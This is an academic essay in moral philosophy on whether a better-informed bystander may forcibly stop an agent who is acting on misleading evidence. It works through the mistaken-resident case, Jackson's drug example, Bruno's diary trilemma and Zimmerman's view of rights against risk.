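# When a bystander knows more than the person acting: may the bystander step in?

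## The case of the mistaken resident and the terms needed to judge it

The ethics of defence is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with harming people to stop them from harming others. In the simplest cases, an attacker knows what he is doing and his target is innocent. Strict pacifists aside, nearly everyone agrees that the target may fight back and that other people may help. Harder cases arise when the person about to do the harm is making an honest mistake. She has good evidence that her act is permissible, but it is misleading, and someone will die if she acts. A third party who knows about the mistake then has to decide whether her evidence makes it wrong to interfere.

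Three roles recur in these cases. The agent is the person about to act. The victim is the innocent person whom the act will in fact kill or harm. The bystander is a third party who is under no threat and has, or claims to have, better information than the agent.

### The resident and the twin

Saba Bazargan's *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats* (2014) sets the standard case in a small town where a serial killer who kills without warning is on the loose. The killer's long-lost identical twin, whom nobody knows about, is passing through. One night the twin stops at a random house to ask for directions. The resident answers the door armed because people have harassed her in the past. She sees what looks like the killer and shoots at once, reasonably believing that she has to do so to save her own life.

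Bazargan then adds a disinterested bystander who can act just before the shot. He can only kill the resident to save the twin, or do nothing, in which case the resident kills the twin. He cannot shout a warning or grab the gun. Neither the resident nor the twin has done anything blameworthy. Bazargan calls the dilemma a "pressure point" in the ethics of defence, because anyone who answers it is committed to some view about what makes defensive killing permissible in general.

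Bazargan credits the original case to the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in *Killing the innocent in self-defense* (1994). In Jeff McMahan's version, from *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), the twin's car breaks down on a stormy night. He knocks to ask for a telephone, and the frightened resident lunges at him with a knife. There is no bystander in this version. McMahan asks whether the twin may kill the resident to save himself, and reports that most people believe he may.

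That answer does not automatically carry over to a bystander. Some philosophers think that people may give their own lives extra weight simply because they are theirs, and that this permits some killing in self-defence that would otherwise be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) points out that this permission may not extend to strangers. A bystander with no tie to either party needs a justification that anyone in his position could use.

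The versions also differ in how good the resident's evidence is. A reader of Bazargan's story may feel that she fired too quickly. *Mortal Mistakes* (Christie 2022) discusses a version by Jonathan Quong that leaves less room for this complaint, because the authorities have warned the resident that the killer will certainly attack anyone on sight. Someone who still thinks she should have waited is rejecting a premise of the case, that a reasonable person with her evidence would believe they were under attack.

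### Three senses of "wrong"

Many people will want to say both that it is wrong for the resident to shoot and that it isn't. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit offered a way to say both without contradiction. He starts from an ordinary sense of "wrong", which he leaves undefined. One can read it as "mustn't be done", following *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* in The Philosophers' Magazine. Parfit then uses this ordinary sense to define three others.

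- An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for an agent who knew every morally relevant fact. The resident's shot is wrong in this sense. It does no good, and the twin has done nothing to lose his right to life.
- An act is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reason to believe, and that those beliefs were true. The resident's shot is not wrong in this sense. If the man at the door were the killer, she could permissibly shoot him.
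- An act is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's actual beliefs about the facts were true, whether or not she has good grounds for them. The shot is not wrong in this sense either, since the resident believes what her evidence supports.

In the standard case the resident's beliefs match her evidence, so it takes variants to show why both of the last two senses are needed. In one variant, the resident has heard nothing about a killer but panics and becomes convinced that whoever knocks after dark has come to murder her. Her shot is permissible relative to her beliefs and wrong relative to her evidence. In another, she has heard the warnings but dismisses them for no good reason, takes the caller for a harmless stranger and shoots him out of spite. Her shot is permissible relative to her evidence, but relative to her beliefs it is murder. Christie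 describes a case with the same structure as the second, in which a man ignores good evidence that diverting a runaway trolley would save five people, and diverts it anyway because he hates the woman on the other track.

In each of these variants, the twin is equally innocent and is about to die. The variants differ in the resident, and perhaps in how much she could complain if somebody stopped her.

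Parfit's phrase "the available evidence" does not specify to whom the evidence must be available. It could be the agent, someone else in the room, or nobody present. The Philosophers' Magazine article lists several questions one might ask about the same act, including whether it would be wrong given what *we* know, even if the agent does not know it. That is the bystander's question, and it is not among Parfit's three senses. The bystander need not know all the facts, but he knows who is at the door and the resident does not. As long as that fact settles the matter, his verdict will agree with the fact-relative verdict. The two can differ if he has missed something too.

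Some would rather not give "wrong" so many senses. They could keep one sense and specify whether an act is wrong given all the facts or wrong given only her evidence. The article in The Philosophers' Magazine rejects this approach, arguing that no fact makes an act wrong by itself. For example, a promise binds the person who made it only if nobody forced her to make it, so it is unclear what she ought to do "given only" that she promised. Bazargan mentions a different doubt, that a harm nobody could have foreseen is unfortunate rather than wrong, like the damage from a tornado. People who share this doubt can say instead that the shot has bad consequences and no good ones to make up for them, but they still have to decide whether the bystander may step in.

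### The Sugar case, and two views about "ought"

Parfit's distinctions leave open which sense settles what a person ought to do, all things considered. According to objectivism, what one ought to do depends on all the facts, known or not. According to perspectivism, which some authors call prospectivism, it depends only on the facts within one's epistemic reach, roughly those one knows or could find out.

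Daniele Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, illustrates the difference with a nonviolent case. Host has Guest over for tea, and Guest asks for a tablespoon of sugar. Neither knows that the sugar contains an undetectable poison, which will kill Guest if Host puts it in the cup. An objectivist concludes that Host ought not to serve the sugar, but can add that Host is blameless for serving it. A perspectivist concludes that Host ought to serve it, because Guest asked for it and the strongest reason against serving it that Host could be aware of is something like too much sugar being unhealthy.

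For perspectivists like Bruno, Host's reasons are truths that Host is in a position to know, for instance that the pot has always held sugar before and that nobody seems to have tampered with it. "This is pure sugar" is not among those reasons, because it is false. Subjectivism, a more radical view, makes Host's reasons depend on whatever Host believes, as if those beliefs were true. So objectivism corresponds to the fact-relative sense of "wrong", perspectivism to the evidence-relative sense, and subjectivism to the belief-relative sense. Objectivists and perspectivists argue mainly about risk and about whether an "ought" must be able to guide the person it applies to.

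The Sugar case is a useful check on intuitions drawn from the resident's case. The resident means to kill, and she is partly mistaken about the twin's rights, since she thinks he has lost his right not to be shot. Host means no harm to anyone and makes no mistake about what Guest is owed in general. The acts also differ in how risky they look to the person acting. Bazargan holds that the resident is slightly morally responsible for the threat, though not blameworthy, because she could recognise that shooting anyone, even an apparent murderer, is morally risky. Spooning sugar into a cup is not a risky type of act, so by the same standard Host presumably bears no responsibility.

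The bystander's position also differs. Someone who saw the poison go into the pot could say so, or knock the cup off the table. Bruno, who is looking for the best way for perspectivists to solve a problem about rights, remarks in passing that others may stop such an agent "in reasonable ways" even though she is doing nothing wrong. Hardly anyone would object to a warning or a spilled cup. In the doorway case, the bystander can stop the agent only by killing her, and it is much less clear that this is reasonable.

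### Rights, liability and the lesser evil

A constraint is a moral prohibition that holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good. The prohibition on killing innocent people is the usual example. It applies to the bystander as much as to the resident, so he may not shoot her merely because he finds the twin's death slightly worse than hers.

A claim right is a right that one person holds against another, who owes the holder a matching duty. In Bruno's example, if a diary's owner has a right that her flatmate not read it, the flatmate owes it to her not to read it, and reading it would wrong her in particular. Philosophers in this field say that someone who acts against a right *infringes* it if they have an adequate justification and *violates* it if they do not.

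If the bystander may kill the resident, there are two familiar explanations. One is that the resident is liable, meaning she has forfeited her right not to suffer a certain defensive harm, so that the harm does not wrong her. McMahan separates liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die, whereas liability gives no such reason. Whether the resident is liable matters a good deal, and Christie takes from Quong four common consequences of liability: harming the liable person is much easier to justify, she has no right to fight back, third parties may step in against her, and nobody owes her compensation afterwards.

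The other explanation is a lesser-evil justification, in which the person keeps her right but the bystander may override it because the alternative is much worse. The standard example is an engineer who turns a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one workman. The workman has forfeited nothing, and many people think somebody owes compensation for his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the good achieved has to exceed the harm by a wide margin because his right still counts.

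Neither explanation fits the resident's case well. She has done only what was permissible on her evidence, so it is harsh to say that she has forfeited her life. Killing her would also save only one life, which does not seem enough for a lesser-evil justification, since that requires preventing much more harm than one causes. Yet if the bystander does not step in, an innocent man dies because of a mistake he had no part in. Theories of liability differ mainly over how to resolve this problem.

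### Separating the bystander's questions

The question "What should the bystander do?" contains at least six questions, and answering one does not necessarily settle the others.

One question is whether the resident's act is wrong, and in which sense. The answer bears directly on the bystander if McMahan is right that outsiders may act to prevent a rights violation but must not kill someone to stop her from doing what is morally justified. McMahan means justified by the facts, so the resident's good evidence does not bring her under the rule's protection. A perspectivist who accepted the same rule might have to say that it does. A separate question is whether the twin has a claim right against the resident. One could hold that the resident acts permissibly and still wrongs him, or that nobody can owe a duty that she has no way of knowing she is about to break.

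Whether the bystander may intervene at all and what he may do if so are separate questions. Bazargan's version combines them by allowing him only one means. This is fair for testing theories of killing, but it can mislead. Deciding that the bystander may not shoot the resident does not settle whether he may intervene in another way, and in most real cases he could call out or push the gun barrel aside. Defensive force must also be necessary, meaning that no less harmful means would avert the threat. Shooting meets this requirement here only because the case rules out every other means.

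Whether the resident may defend herself if the bystander attacks depends partly on what justifies the attack. If she is liable to it, the common view is that she may not resist. If he is overriding a right she still has, some philosophers think she may. She also has no way to tell him from a friend of the killer.

Finally, Bazargan does not explain how the bystander could know who is at the door. Nobody is aware that the killer has a twin, yet a third party is present who can save the twin's life. This hardly matters for Bazargan's purposes, because the question is what the bystander may do given the facts, and most of the philosophical debate about defence has proceeded in the same way. It would matter to a real bystander, because a man who is certain that the caller is harmless may be wrong, and if he acts on that mistake he kills a woman who was defending herself against a murderer.

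It helps to assume at first that the bystander knows he is right, and to consider doubt later. How sure he must be before shooting the resident matters only if he may shoot when he is certainly right. If he may, the required certainty probably depends on how much harm he intends to do.

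## Deciding whether the agent acts wrongly or permissibly

Suppose the bystander knows that the man at the door is the harmless twin. One way to tell whether the resident is acting wrongly is to ask what others may do to stop her. We do not normally think strangers may use force against someone acting permissibly. So if the bystander may use force against the resident, that looks like evidence that the resident is acting wrongly.

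### The argument from intervention

In numbered steps, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. If an act is permissible, a third party may not forcibly prevent it.
2. The informed bystander may forcibly prevent this act.
3. So the act is impermissible, whatever the agent's evidence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it contradicts perspectivism, since the resident's evidence permits the shot. The second premise is easy to accept when the force is slight. Benjamin Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, discusses a case by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in which Billy comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips his hallway switch. Through coincidences nobody could have predicted, this sends a flash of electricity into the house next door and badly burns Alice. Thomson holds that Billy was obligated not to flip the switch, while T. M. Scanlon holds that flipping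 it was permissible. Neither adds a bystander to the case, but hardly anyone would object if someone who knew what was about to happen, and had no time to explain, grabbed Billy's wrist.

Peter Graham's "'Ought' and Ability" (2011) uses this kind of reasoning against the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which nobody can be obligated to do what she cannot do. According to Clayton Littlejohn's *Does 'Ought' Still Imply 'Can'?* (2012), Graham thinks that our intuitions about justified intervention help to settle whether the person we stop by force would have acted permissibly. This view could threaten the principle. Suppose a passenger has an irresistible compulsion to strangle whoever is sitting next to him. Other passengers may surely hold him down. If that shows that the strangling is impermissible, then he is obligated not to do something that he cannot help doing.

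Littlejohn defends the principle and argues that non-consequentialists (people who think that morality is about more than producing good outcomes) can accommodate Graham's intuitions. Anyone who accepts both that the passengers may hold the man down and that he breaches no obligation must justify the force by something other than wrongdoing on his part. The most obvious candidate is the threat to the person whose neck he is about to squeeze.

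The resident is not compelled to act. She can lower the gun, though she has no reason to think she should, so the principle that "ought" implies "can" does not free her from an obligation to lower it. But her defenders can make a similar reply. If the fact that force against the strangler is permissible does not prove that he breaches an obligation, the same fact about force against her does not prove that she does. Whether that reply is worth making depends on how strong the case is that her evidence determines what she may do.

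### Jackson's three drugs

The best-known argument for perspectivism comes from an example that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Michael Zimmerman later added numbers to it, which Holly Smith sets out in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (2011). Jill, a physician, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. She has three drugs. She knows that drug B will partially cure him, and that one of drugs A and C will cure him completely while the other will kill him, but she has no way to tell which. In fact, A is the complete cure.

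| Option | What Jill's evidence supports | Expected value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Certain partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | 50% complete cure (50), 50% death (−100) | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Certain permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability given Jill's evidence. For drug A that is half of 50 plus half of −100, or −25. Drug B has a much higher expected value, so a careful doctor gives it even though she is certain that one of the other drugs would be better.

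This does not depend much on the exact figures. With these values, Jill would have to be more than 93 per cent sure that a drug was the cure before it became a better bet than B. If clearing up a rash is worth 50, −100 is too small a penalty for a death, and at −10,000 she would have to be about 99.9 per cent sure.

According to objectivism, Jill ought to give drug A. Zimmerman argues that this cannot be right. He says that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong overall. A conscientious Jill would give drug B, though she knows it isn't the best option. If she were an objectivist, she would therefore believe that giving it was wrong. He concludes that objectivism is not the correct account of the "ought" that conscientious people care about.

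Kiesewetter (2011), in *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent*, thinks that objectivism could even lead Jill to choose unreasonably. She must withhold drug B in order to give the drug that she objectively ought to give, so if she is an objectivist, she seems to have to conclude that she ought to withhold B. Since rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, she would then be under rational pressure to take a 50 per cent risk of killing John for a 50 per cent chance of clearing up his skin. Objectivists commonly answer that Jill would be blameworthy for not giving B, even though B is not what she ought to give. Kiesewetter replies that this does not explain how thinking about what she ought to do could ever lead her to the one reasonable choice, giving B.

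This argument seems strong for Jill's case but is weaker for the resident's, because the resident has no doubts about what she is facing. "Do what is best given all the facts" is useless advice to Jill, but the resident can follow it, or try to, and it leads her to shoot. To extend the argument to the resident, perspectivists have to say that a single "ought" governs all deliberation and that Jill's case shows which one it is. That is reasonable, but someone who accepts Parfit's several senses of "wrong" can reject it.

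Constraints also raise a difficulty. In *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, Elinor Mason (2013) imagines an agent facing three buttons. Button A will kill one person. One of buttons B and C will kill 1,000 people and the other nobody, but the agent cannot tell which is which. Mason thinks an absolutist about killing can only tell the agent to kill no one, which the agent has no way of doing intentionally. Mason accepts perspectivism (she calls it "prospectivism") only where rightness depends on how much good an act does, because partial success then counts for something. Kiesewetter (2018) similarly argues against Zimmerman that cases like Jill's work only against theories on which the features that make acts right come in degrees. The resident is about to breach the constraint on killing the innocent, and for an absolutist that settles the matter. But most people who accept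 the constraint are not absolutists, so they still have to account for Jill's case.

### Knowingly doing a small wrong

Graham defends objectivism by arguing that conscientious people sometimes knowingly do wrong. Objective wrongs vary in gravity. Giving John the safe drug is a minor wrong, since it leaves him a little worse off than he could have been, and killing him is a grave one. A conscientious Jill cares about how wrong her act might be as well as whether it is wrong, so she knowingly commits the minor wrong to avoid a serious risk of committing the grave one.

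Zimmerman responds that Graham's view is the same as his, put in different words. Both philosophers would have Jill give drug B. Zimmerman calls this right, while Graham calls it wrong but says a conscientious person would do it.

Smith later argued that this response leads to a dilemma. Either Graham's theory sometimes recommends different acts from Zimmerman's, and those recommendations are implausible, or it always recommends the same acts and so does not seriously challenge Zimmerman's.

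In Jill's case, suppose we measure the wrongness of an act by how far its value falls short of that of the best available option. Giving B then scores 10, because 40 is 10 less than 50. Giving A or C carries a 50 per cent risk of scoring 150, so its expected wrongness is 75. Jill should therefore give B. Minimising expected wrongness on this measure always yields the same choice as maximising expected value, so Graham would have to measure wrongness differently to get a different result. Suppose that any wrong act, however minor, scores an extra 200 points. Giving B then scores 210 for certain, while giving A or C has an expected score of 175. This implies that Jill should gamble with John's life for a chance of avoiding wrongdoing, which nobody wants to accept.

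Mason reaches much the same verdict. She argues that if degrees of wrongness can be quantified, they are degrees of badness under another name, and if they can't, nobody can say how much risk of a worse wrong is worth taking. She also finds it odd to say that we ought to do wrong, when objectivists could say that the safe drug is not the *best* option.

None of this establishes Zimmerman's view. In a 2011 note, Smith turns his argument against it. Harry, a physician, is treating Renee for a tremor. If he does nothing, at worst she will lose the use of her right foot. One of the two available treatments might leave her without the use of her left hand, and the other without the use of her right hand, which would be worse still. Harry has no idea how probable any of these outcomes is. A reliable senior colleague tells him only that doing nothing would not maximise expected value. Smith thinks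 that a conscientious Harry would still do nothing, because he would not risk one of Renee's hands. But he would then knowingly do what is wrong on Zimmerman's view, so by Zimmerman's own reasoning that view must be false. One could replace it with a rule that minimises the worst possible loss, but a case with even less information would presumably be a counterexample to that rule too. Smith concludes that this style of argument cannot establish any account of obligation.

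Zimmerman changed his view in response to the case, and came to hold that only evidence the agent has actually taken into account affects what she ought to do. The case also shows how a bystander who knows more can fail to help. Harry's colleague gives him a verdict without the probabilities behind it, which is nothing Harry can sensibly act on.

*What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), a blog post about Graham's book on the subject, suggests that there may be nothing left to argue about, because probably no one would disagree with either of two claims. The first is Graham's claim that what a conscientious person ultimately cares about is objective and comes in degrees. The second is that she should decide by asking what she ought to do on her evidence, since that gives her the best prospect of achieving what she cares about.

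The blog post also argues that a conscientious person's ultimate concern cannot be to avoid doing wrong. If it were, she would have some reason to welcome becoming incompetent, because morality would then demand so little of her that she could hardly fail. No conscientious person would welcome that. Graham's *Subjectivism and the morally conscientious person's concern to avoid acting wrongly* does treat avoiding wrongdoing as the main concern, and argues from it against "subjectivism", his name for a family of views that includes perspectivism. The blog post's view seems more plausible. If the resident is conscientious, she cares about not killing an innocent man, and she would want somebody to push the gun aside even if she would not have acted wrongly by firing.

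### The problem of advice

Perspectivists have more trouble when the better-informed person speaks. Suppose Jill asks her colleague Jack what she ought to do, and Jack knows that A is the cure. "You ought to give A" is plainly the right answer. But Jill's evidence supports giving B, so on a simple version of perspectivism Jack's answer is false. The same problem arises when the bystander shouts "You mustn't shoot!" at the resident, whose evidence permits shooting. Objectivists avoid this problem because on their view the adviser is just reporting what the facts require, and Graham's book includes an argument from advice against his opponents.

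The blog post has a good reply to Graham: advisers who know only a little more than the agent also tell her what she "ought" to do. Suppose a colleague has heard of a fourth drug that is safe and slightly more effective than B, but knows no better than Jill whether A or C would kill the patient. He will tell her that she ought to give the fourth drug, even though he knows it is not the best one. So ordinary advice does not consistently follow the objective "ought" either.

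Perspectivists still have to explain Jack's advice. Kiesewetter rejects several easy answers in his two articles. Zimmerman once said that Jack would be morally justified in giving this advice even if it was not true at the time, but Jill will take it as true, not as a well-meant lie. Others say that the adviser anticipates a truth, as when someone giving directions says "You want to go left at the light." That too makes the advice literally false when Jack gives it. Jack might instead mean what Jill ought to do relative to *his* evidence. But then he has answered a question she did not ask, and she has no reason to take back her earlier conclusion, though she naturally would take it back ("Oh, you're right").

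Kiesewetter's own solution is that what Jill ought to do when the moment comes depends on the evidence she will have then. When Jack tells her that A is the cure, he changes that evidence, so "You ought to give A" is true when he says it. To explain why it makes sense for Jill to look things up the night before, Kiesewetter refines this to say that what she ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have tomorrow if she looked for evidence as she ought to in the meantime. His 2018 article states the idea in terms of reasons: a fact is a reason for someone now to do something later only if it would be part of her evidence at that later time, supposing she acted on all her decisive reasons until then.

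Kiesewetter accepts what this implies for cases where the adviser's information does not reach or persuade the agent. If Jack is within earshot and Jill distrusts him for no good reason, she ought to give A, because she is ignoring evidence available to her. She ought to give B if he is out of earshot, if she has good reason to distrust him, or if he keeps the information to himself. In the last case, he could truly say that she ought to give B, but this would be misleading, since people who say what someone ought to do imply that they are using the best information they can make available.

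This view implies that whether the resident in the doorway case may shoot depends partly on the bystander. If he calls out in time and she has reason to believe him, it becomes wrong for her to shoot. If he cannot call out, or if for all she can tell he is working with the killer, it stays permissible. If he could easily have called out but said nothing, he can hardly cite her wrongdoing as his reason for shooting her, because on this view she does nothing wrong, though her shot would have been wrong if he had spoken.

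In Zimmerman's later, more elaborate account of advice, Jill is asking Jack what she would be obligated to do later if both of them did what they ought to do in the meantime. Jack ought to share what he knows, and Jill would then be obligated to give A, so "You ought to give A" is the correct answer.

Kiesewetter objects with a case he calls Jackass, in which Jack knows which drug is the cure but just shrugs. Jill knows that if they both did as they should, she would be obligated to give either A or C. On Zimmerman's reading, she can conclude that B is definitely the wrong answer to her question. Yet when Jack shrugs, a conscientious Jill gives B. Zimmerman therefore faces the same problem he raised for objectivism. He could reply that the question means something different when Jill asks it of herself, but then she would change the subject whenever she went from asking herself to asking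 a colleague, and she doesn't seem to. Kiesewetter suggests asking only what Jill would be obligated to do if *she* did as she ought, and dropping the assumption that obligations about the future depend on present evidence. He sees no argument for that assumption.

On Kiesewetter's view, Jill would have been right to give B if Jack had kept quiet, and is right to give A now that he has spoken. It is therefore not obvious how speaking helps her find out what she ought to do. Kiesewetter concedes that, strictly, it does not. Jack helps because Jill also cares about John's health, and better information lets her serve it better. So even for a perspectivist, the facts about what would be good for John matter to everyone involved, although they don't determine what Jill ought to do.

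### Does justified force show that the act was wrong?

Bazargan's bystander has no time to speak, so a perspectivist must say that the resident may shoot. If the bystander may still stop her, the first premise of the argument from intervention is false. Bruno allows others to stop such an agent in reasonable ways, and so must reject the premise.

An example in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives independent grounds for doing so. A man is about to step onto a bridge that he does not know is unsafe. Mill thinks that if there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. Force is permissible here even though crossing the bridge, while foolish given the facts, wrongs nobody. An objectivist could answer that the man does not want to fall into the river. That is true, but the resident also does not want to kill an innocent man, and Billy does not want to burn Alice.

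The premise is appealing because it conflates a permission to act with a right that others not interfere. People often have both, which is why it is usually wrong to stop someone who is acting permissibly. But according to perspectivism, what a person ought to do depends on her own evidence. What the bystander ought to do therefore depends on his evidence, which is that a harmless man is about to die. Perspectivism doesn't imply that he must let the agent act because she is permitted to. A perspectivist would need a further principle for that, such as Heidi Hurd's correspondence thesis, on which whether an act is justified determines whether others are justified in preventing it. A perspectivist who accepted such a principle would have to stand by while Billy reached for the switch, which seems a good reason not to accept it.

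Objectivists can retreat to the weaker premise that if an act is permissible, a third party may not *seriously harm* the agent to prevent it. This is much more plausible, and Mill's bridge is no counterexample to it. But the second premise must then be that the bystander may seriously harm the resident. It was obvious that he may grab her wrist or push a gun barrel aside. The argument is weakest where we most want help, when he has to kill her to stop her. It is not obvious that he may do that, and someone who is unsure whether he may cannot use the premise to prove that she acts wrongly.

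An objectivist has to call the resident's shot wrong but excused, while a perspectivist has to say it needs no excuse. If the bystander pushes the gun aside, an objectivist can tell the resident afterwards that she was about to do something terrible but that nobody could blame her for it. A perspectivist would say that she was acting as she should but had to be stopped. Both can approve of the push because it saves the twin and does the resident almost no harm.

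The choice between the two views might still matter when the only way to stop the resident is to kill her. McMahan's rule protects only people whose acts the facts justify, and a perspectivist can accept that rule. The two views give different answers only if a theory makes liability to be killed depend on whether the agent acts wrongly, and such a theory must specify the sense of "wrongly". Even then, the objectivist has to explain why a wrong that the resident had no way of recognising makes her liable to be killed. He has established that her act is wrong in a sense in which Billy's is wrong too, but few people would let a bystander kill Billy to spare Alice a burn.

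## Deciding whether the victim keeps a right against the ignorant agent

A bystander who steps in is defending the twin, and defending someone is easiest to justify when another person is about to infringe his rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard view that killing is wrong because people have stringent rights against it. On one popular theory, a person becomes liable to defensive harm only if she is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. *Should You Stand Your Ground?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that a harm is unjust if it will befall someone who has not forfeited or otherwise lost his rights. So if the resident's good evidence means that the twin has no right against her, she may not be threatening an unjust harm, and the bystander loses the most familiar justification for using force.

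Several theories of defence depend on this point. In *In defense of no one*, Bowen (2025) discusses a "Wrong Restriction", under which defensive harm must prevent someone from being wronged. He thinks that Judith Jarvis Thomson's and Jonathan Quong's theories need this restriction, and that McMahan's and Helen Frowe's could do without it, but only after substantial revision.

Littlejohn, in *Is justification just in the head?*, gives an example in which the victim's right seems to determine whom onlookers should help. Agnes knows that Spike, a loan shark, has threatened to kill her over a debt. Spike and his henchmen corner her in a bar and keep coming after she warns them, so she shoots him. In a variant, Agnes has the same evidence, but the men are actors in a play about gangsters, and they reasonably take her for a colleague with a prop gun. Onlookers who know the facts should side with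 Agnes against Spike, but should stop her from shooting the actors. Littlejohn attributes this difference to the actors' right not to be shot, which Spike lacks. The fact that someone will die if she fires can't explain the difference, because it is true in both versions.

### Bruno's trilemma

It is hard for perspectivists to accept this explanation, and Bruno uses a case about a diary to show why. Sam has long wanted to read his flatmate Rayan's diary, and Rayan has never agreed to it. Her identical twin Riya, whom Sam has never heard of, pretends to be Rayan, tells him she is fine with him reading it, and says where to find it. Four claims then conflict:

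1. If Rayan has not consented to Sam reading her diary, she has a right against him that he not read it.
2. She has this right if and only if he owes her a duty not to read it.
3. If he has a duty not to read it, he has a reason not to read it.
4. A fact can be a reason for Sam only if he is in a position to know it.

Rayan has not consented, so by the first three claims Sam has a reason not to read the diary. But that reason would come from her lack of consent, which he has no way of knowing about. By the fourth claim, perspectivism, he therefore has no such reason. An objectivist can reject the fourth claim, but a perspectivist has to reject one of the first three, which is why Bruno calls the problem a trilemma.

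He first states a stronger form of the third claim, that Sam *ought* not to do anything he has a duty not to do. We can reject that version on independent grounds. Suppose Riya is badly injured and paramedics phone to ask for her blood group. Sam knows that the sisters share a blood group and that Rayan's diary records it. He may look, although he owes Rayan an explanation afterwards. The natural description is that Rayan's right still counts but Riya's need outweighs it. This doesn't help with the original case, where Riya deceives Sam, because even an outweighed duty would give him a reason to leave the diary alone, and he has none.

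A perspectivist might instead write exceptions into the right, so that it never covered emergencies or deceptions. Bruno objects that the list of exceptions would be so long that nobody could know what rights they had. The exceptions would also make it harder to explain what people owe each other afterwards. In an example from Joel Feinberg, a hiker breaks into a locked cabin to avoid freezing to death. He acts permissibly but should compensate the owner, and the simplest explanation is that the owner's right applied all along.

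### Rights against risk

Michael Zimmerman rejects the first claim in *Risk and rights*, a chapter of his book *Living with Uncertainty* (2008). He starts from the view that people ought to do whatever is best on their evidence. If what I owe you depends on my evidence, and your rights against me match what I owe you, then your rights against me depend on my evidence too. He concludes that, strictly speaking, people have no rights against being harmed, only rights that others not expose them to risks of harm, with the risk assessed on the other person's evidence.

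The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Living with Uncertainty* quotes a more careful version. Roughly, we have a right that others not put us at risk by failing to do what their evidence recommends, when they owe it to us to do it. The resident can see that there is some small chance that the man at the door is harmless, so a right against *every* evident risk of wrongful harm would protect the twin. The more careful version does not protect him if shooting is the best choice on her evidence. According to the review, Zimmerman accepts that Brenda can likewise be justified in killing Alf, who is no threat to her, if her evidence indicates that his behaviour puts her in grave danger. The review also notes that on this theory people can lose rights that they have neither forfeited nor waived.

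Some rights against risk are easy to accept. Bruno mentions a chef who knowingly serves perishable food left out of the fridge for a long time. The chef wrongs the diners even if, by luck, no dangerous bacteria have formed. It is harder to say which risks count. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* points out that making toast carries a risk, perhaps one in billions, that someone else will die in a fire, and nobody has a right that others not make toast. An obvious fix is to count only risks above some threshold.

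Zimmerman's *Risk, Rights, and Restitution* (2006) applies similar reasoning to an accident. In Thomson's example, she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. Thomson holds that turning on the stove was permissible but that she ought not to have caused the death. Zimmerman argues that these can't both be true, and that because turning on the stove was permissible, it is false that she ought not to have caused the death.

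Littlejohn points out an awkward consequence of this in *Living with Uncertainty*, a critical notice of Zimmerman's book. People who cause harm by acts that did not look risky to them apparently owe their victims no compensation. In another of Littlejohn's examples, Agnes is locked out and breaks a window to get into a house she mistakenly believes is hers. Surely she should pay for the window, and not because she is the person best able to afford it. But if she breached no duty to the owner, it is hard to see why she should be the one to pay.

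### Too few rights and too many

Bruno argues that Zimmerman's theory leaves people with too few rights. On this theory, Rayan's right to privacy would protect her from Sam only until Riya lied to him, even though Rayan did nothing and doesn't know about the lie. The twin in the doorway would likewise lose his right not to be shot, because of evidence about somebody else.

Zimmerman allows that people's evidence can mislead them about morality as well as about ordinary facts, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that slaveholders in the ancient Hittite kingdom had no way of recognising that slavery was wrong. On Zimmerman's view, their slaves had no right against them to be free. Slaves who concluded that they had such a right would have been mistaken, and a movement to free them would have been trying to create the right rather than to get the slaveholders to respect it.

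In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Zimmerman's later book, *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* (2014), raises a similar objection about a Nazi doctor who honestly believes that his prisoners' misery counts for nothing. The reviewer thinks a perspectivist could avoid this result by holding that everyone has evidence that human suffering matters. Even if that works, it doesn't help the twin, because the resident has made an ordinary factual mistake about who the twin is, so the diary case is the more relevant objection here.

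Bruno also objects that the theory gives people rights they would not want. Fang falls ill abroad and tries to tell a doctor that she is fatally allergic to penicillin. They share no language, and the doctor takes her distress as a plea for urgent treatment. Fang has a right to good treatment, and on the doctor's evidence good treatment means penicillin, so she apparently has a right to the drug that will kill her. A perspectivist can reasonably say that the doctor ought to give the drug, but it is much odder to say that Fang has a *right* to it, since she has every reason to hope that the doctor won't give it. She may not even be able to waive this right, because the doctor would not understand her.

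Zimmerman could accept all of this, and Bruno concedes that none of it is conclusive. Zimmerman does accept that an innocent defendant has no right to an acquittal if the prosecution has made a compelling case in good faith, though he adds that the defendant doesn't deserve to be punished. The reviewer finds this "bracing, though not implausible". If I lend you a book and you completely forget about it, the reviewer thinks I obviously still have a right to get it back. On Zimmerman's view, this depends on what you are still justified in believing.

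Bruno thinks that people have rights against both risk and harm, and that Zimmerman is wrong to deny rights against harm. Suppose Rayan had validly consented, but Sam read the diary despite suspecting that someone had pressured her. He would owe her an apology for his disregard, even though he did not invade her privacy. After Riya's trick, Sam has shown no disregard, but Rayan has still lost her privacy and can ask him to make up for it. The resident's case is like the trick. She has not been reckless with the twin's life, so a right against recklessness would not help him, but he may still have a right not to be killed.

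### A right that gives the agent no reason

Bruno himself rejects the third claim in the trilemma. On his view, a duty gives someone a reason to comply unless she lacks access to the facts that ground it. Rayan keeps her right and Sam keeps his duty, but Sam has no reason to comply with it. If he reads the diary, he infringes her right without violating it, and he does nothing he ought not to do.

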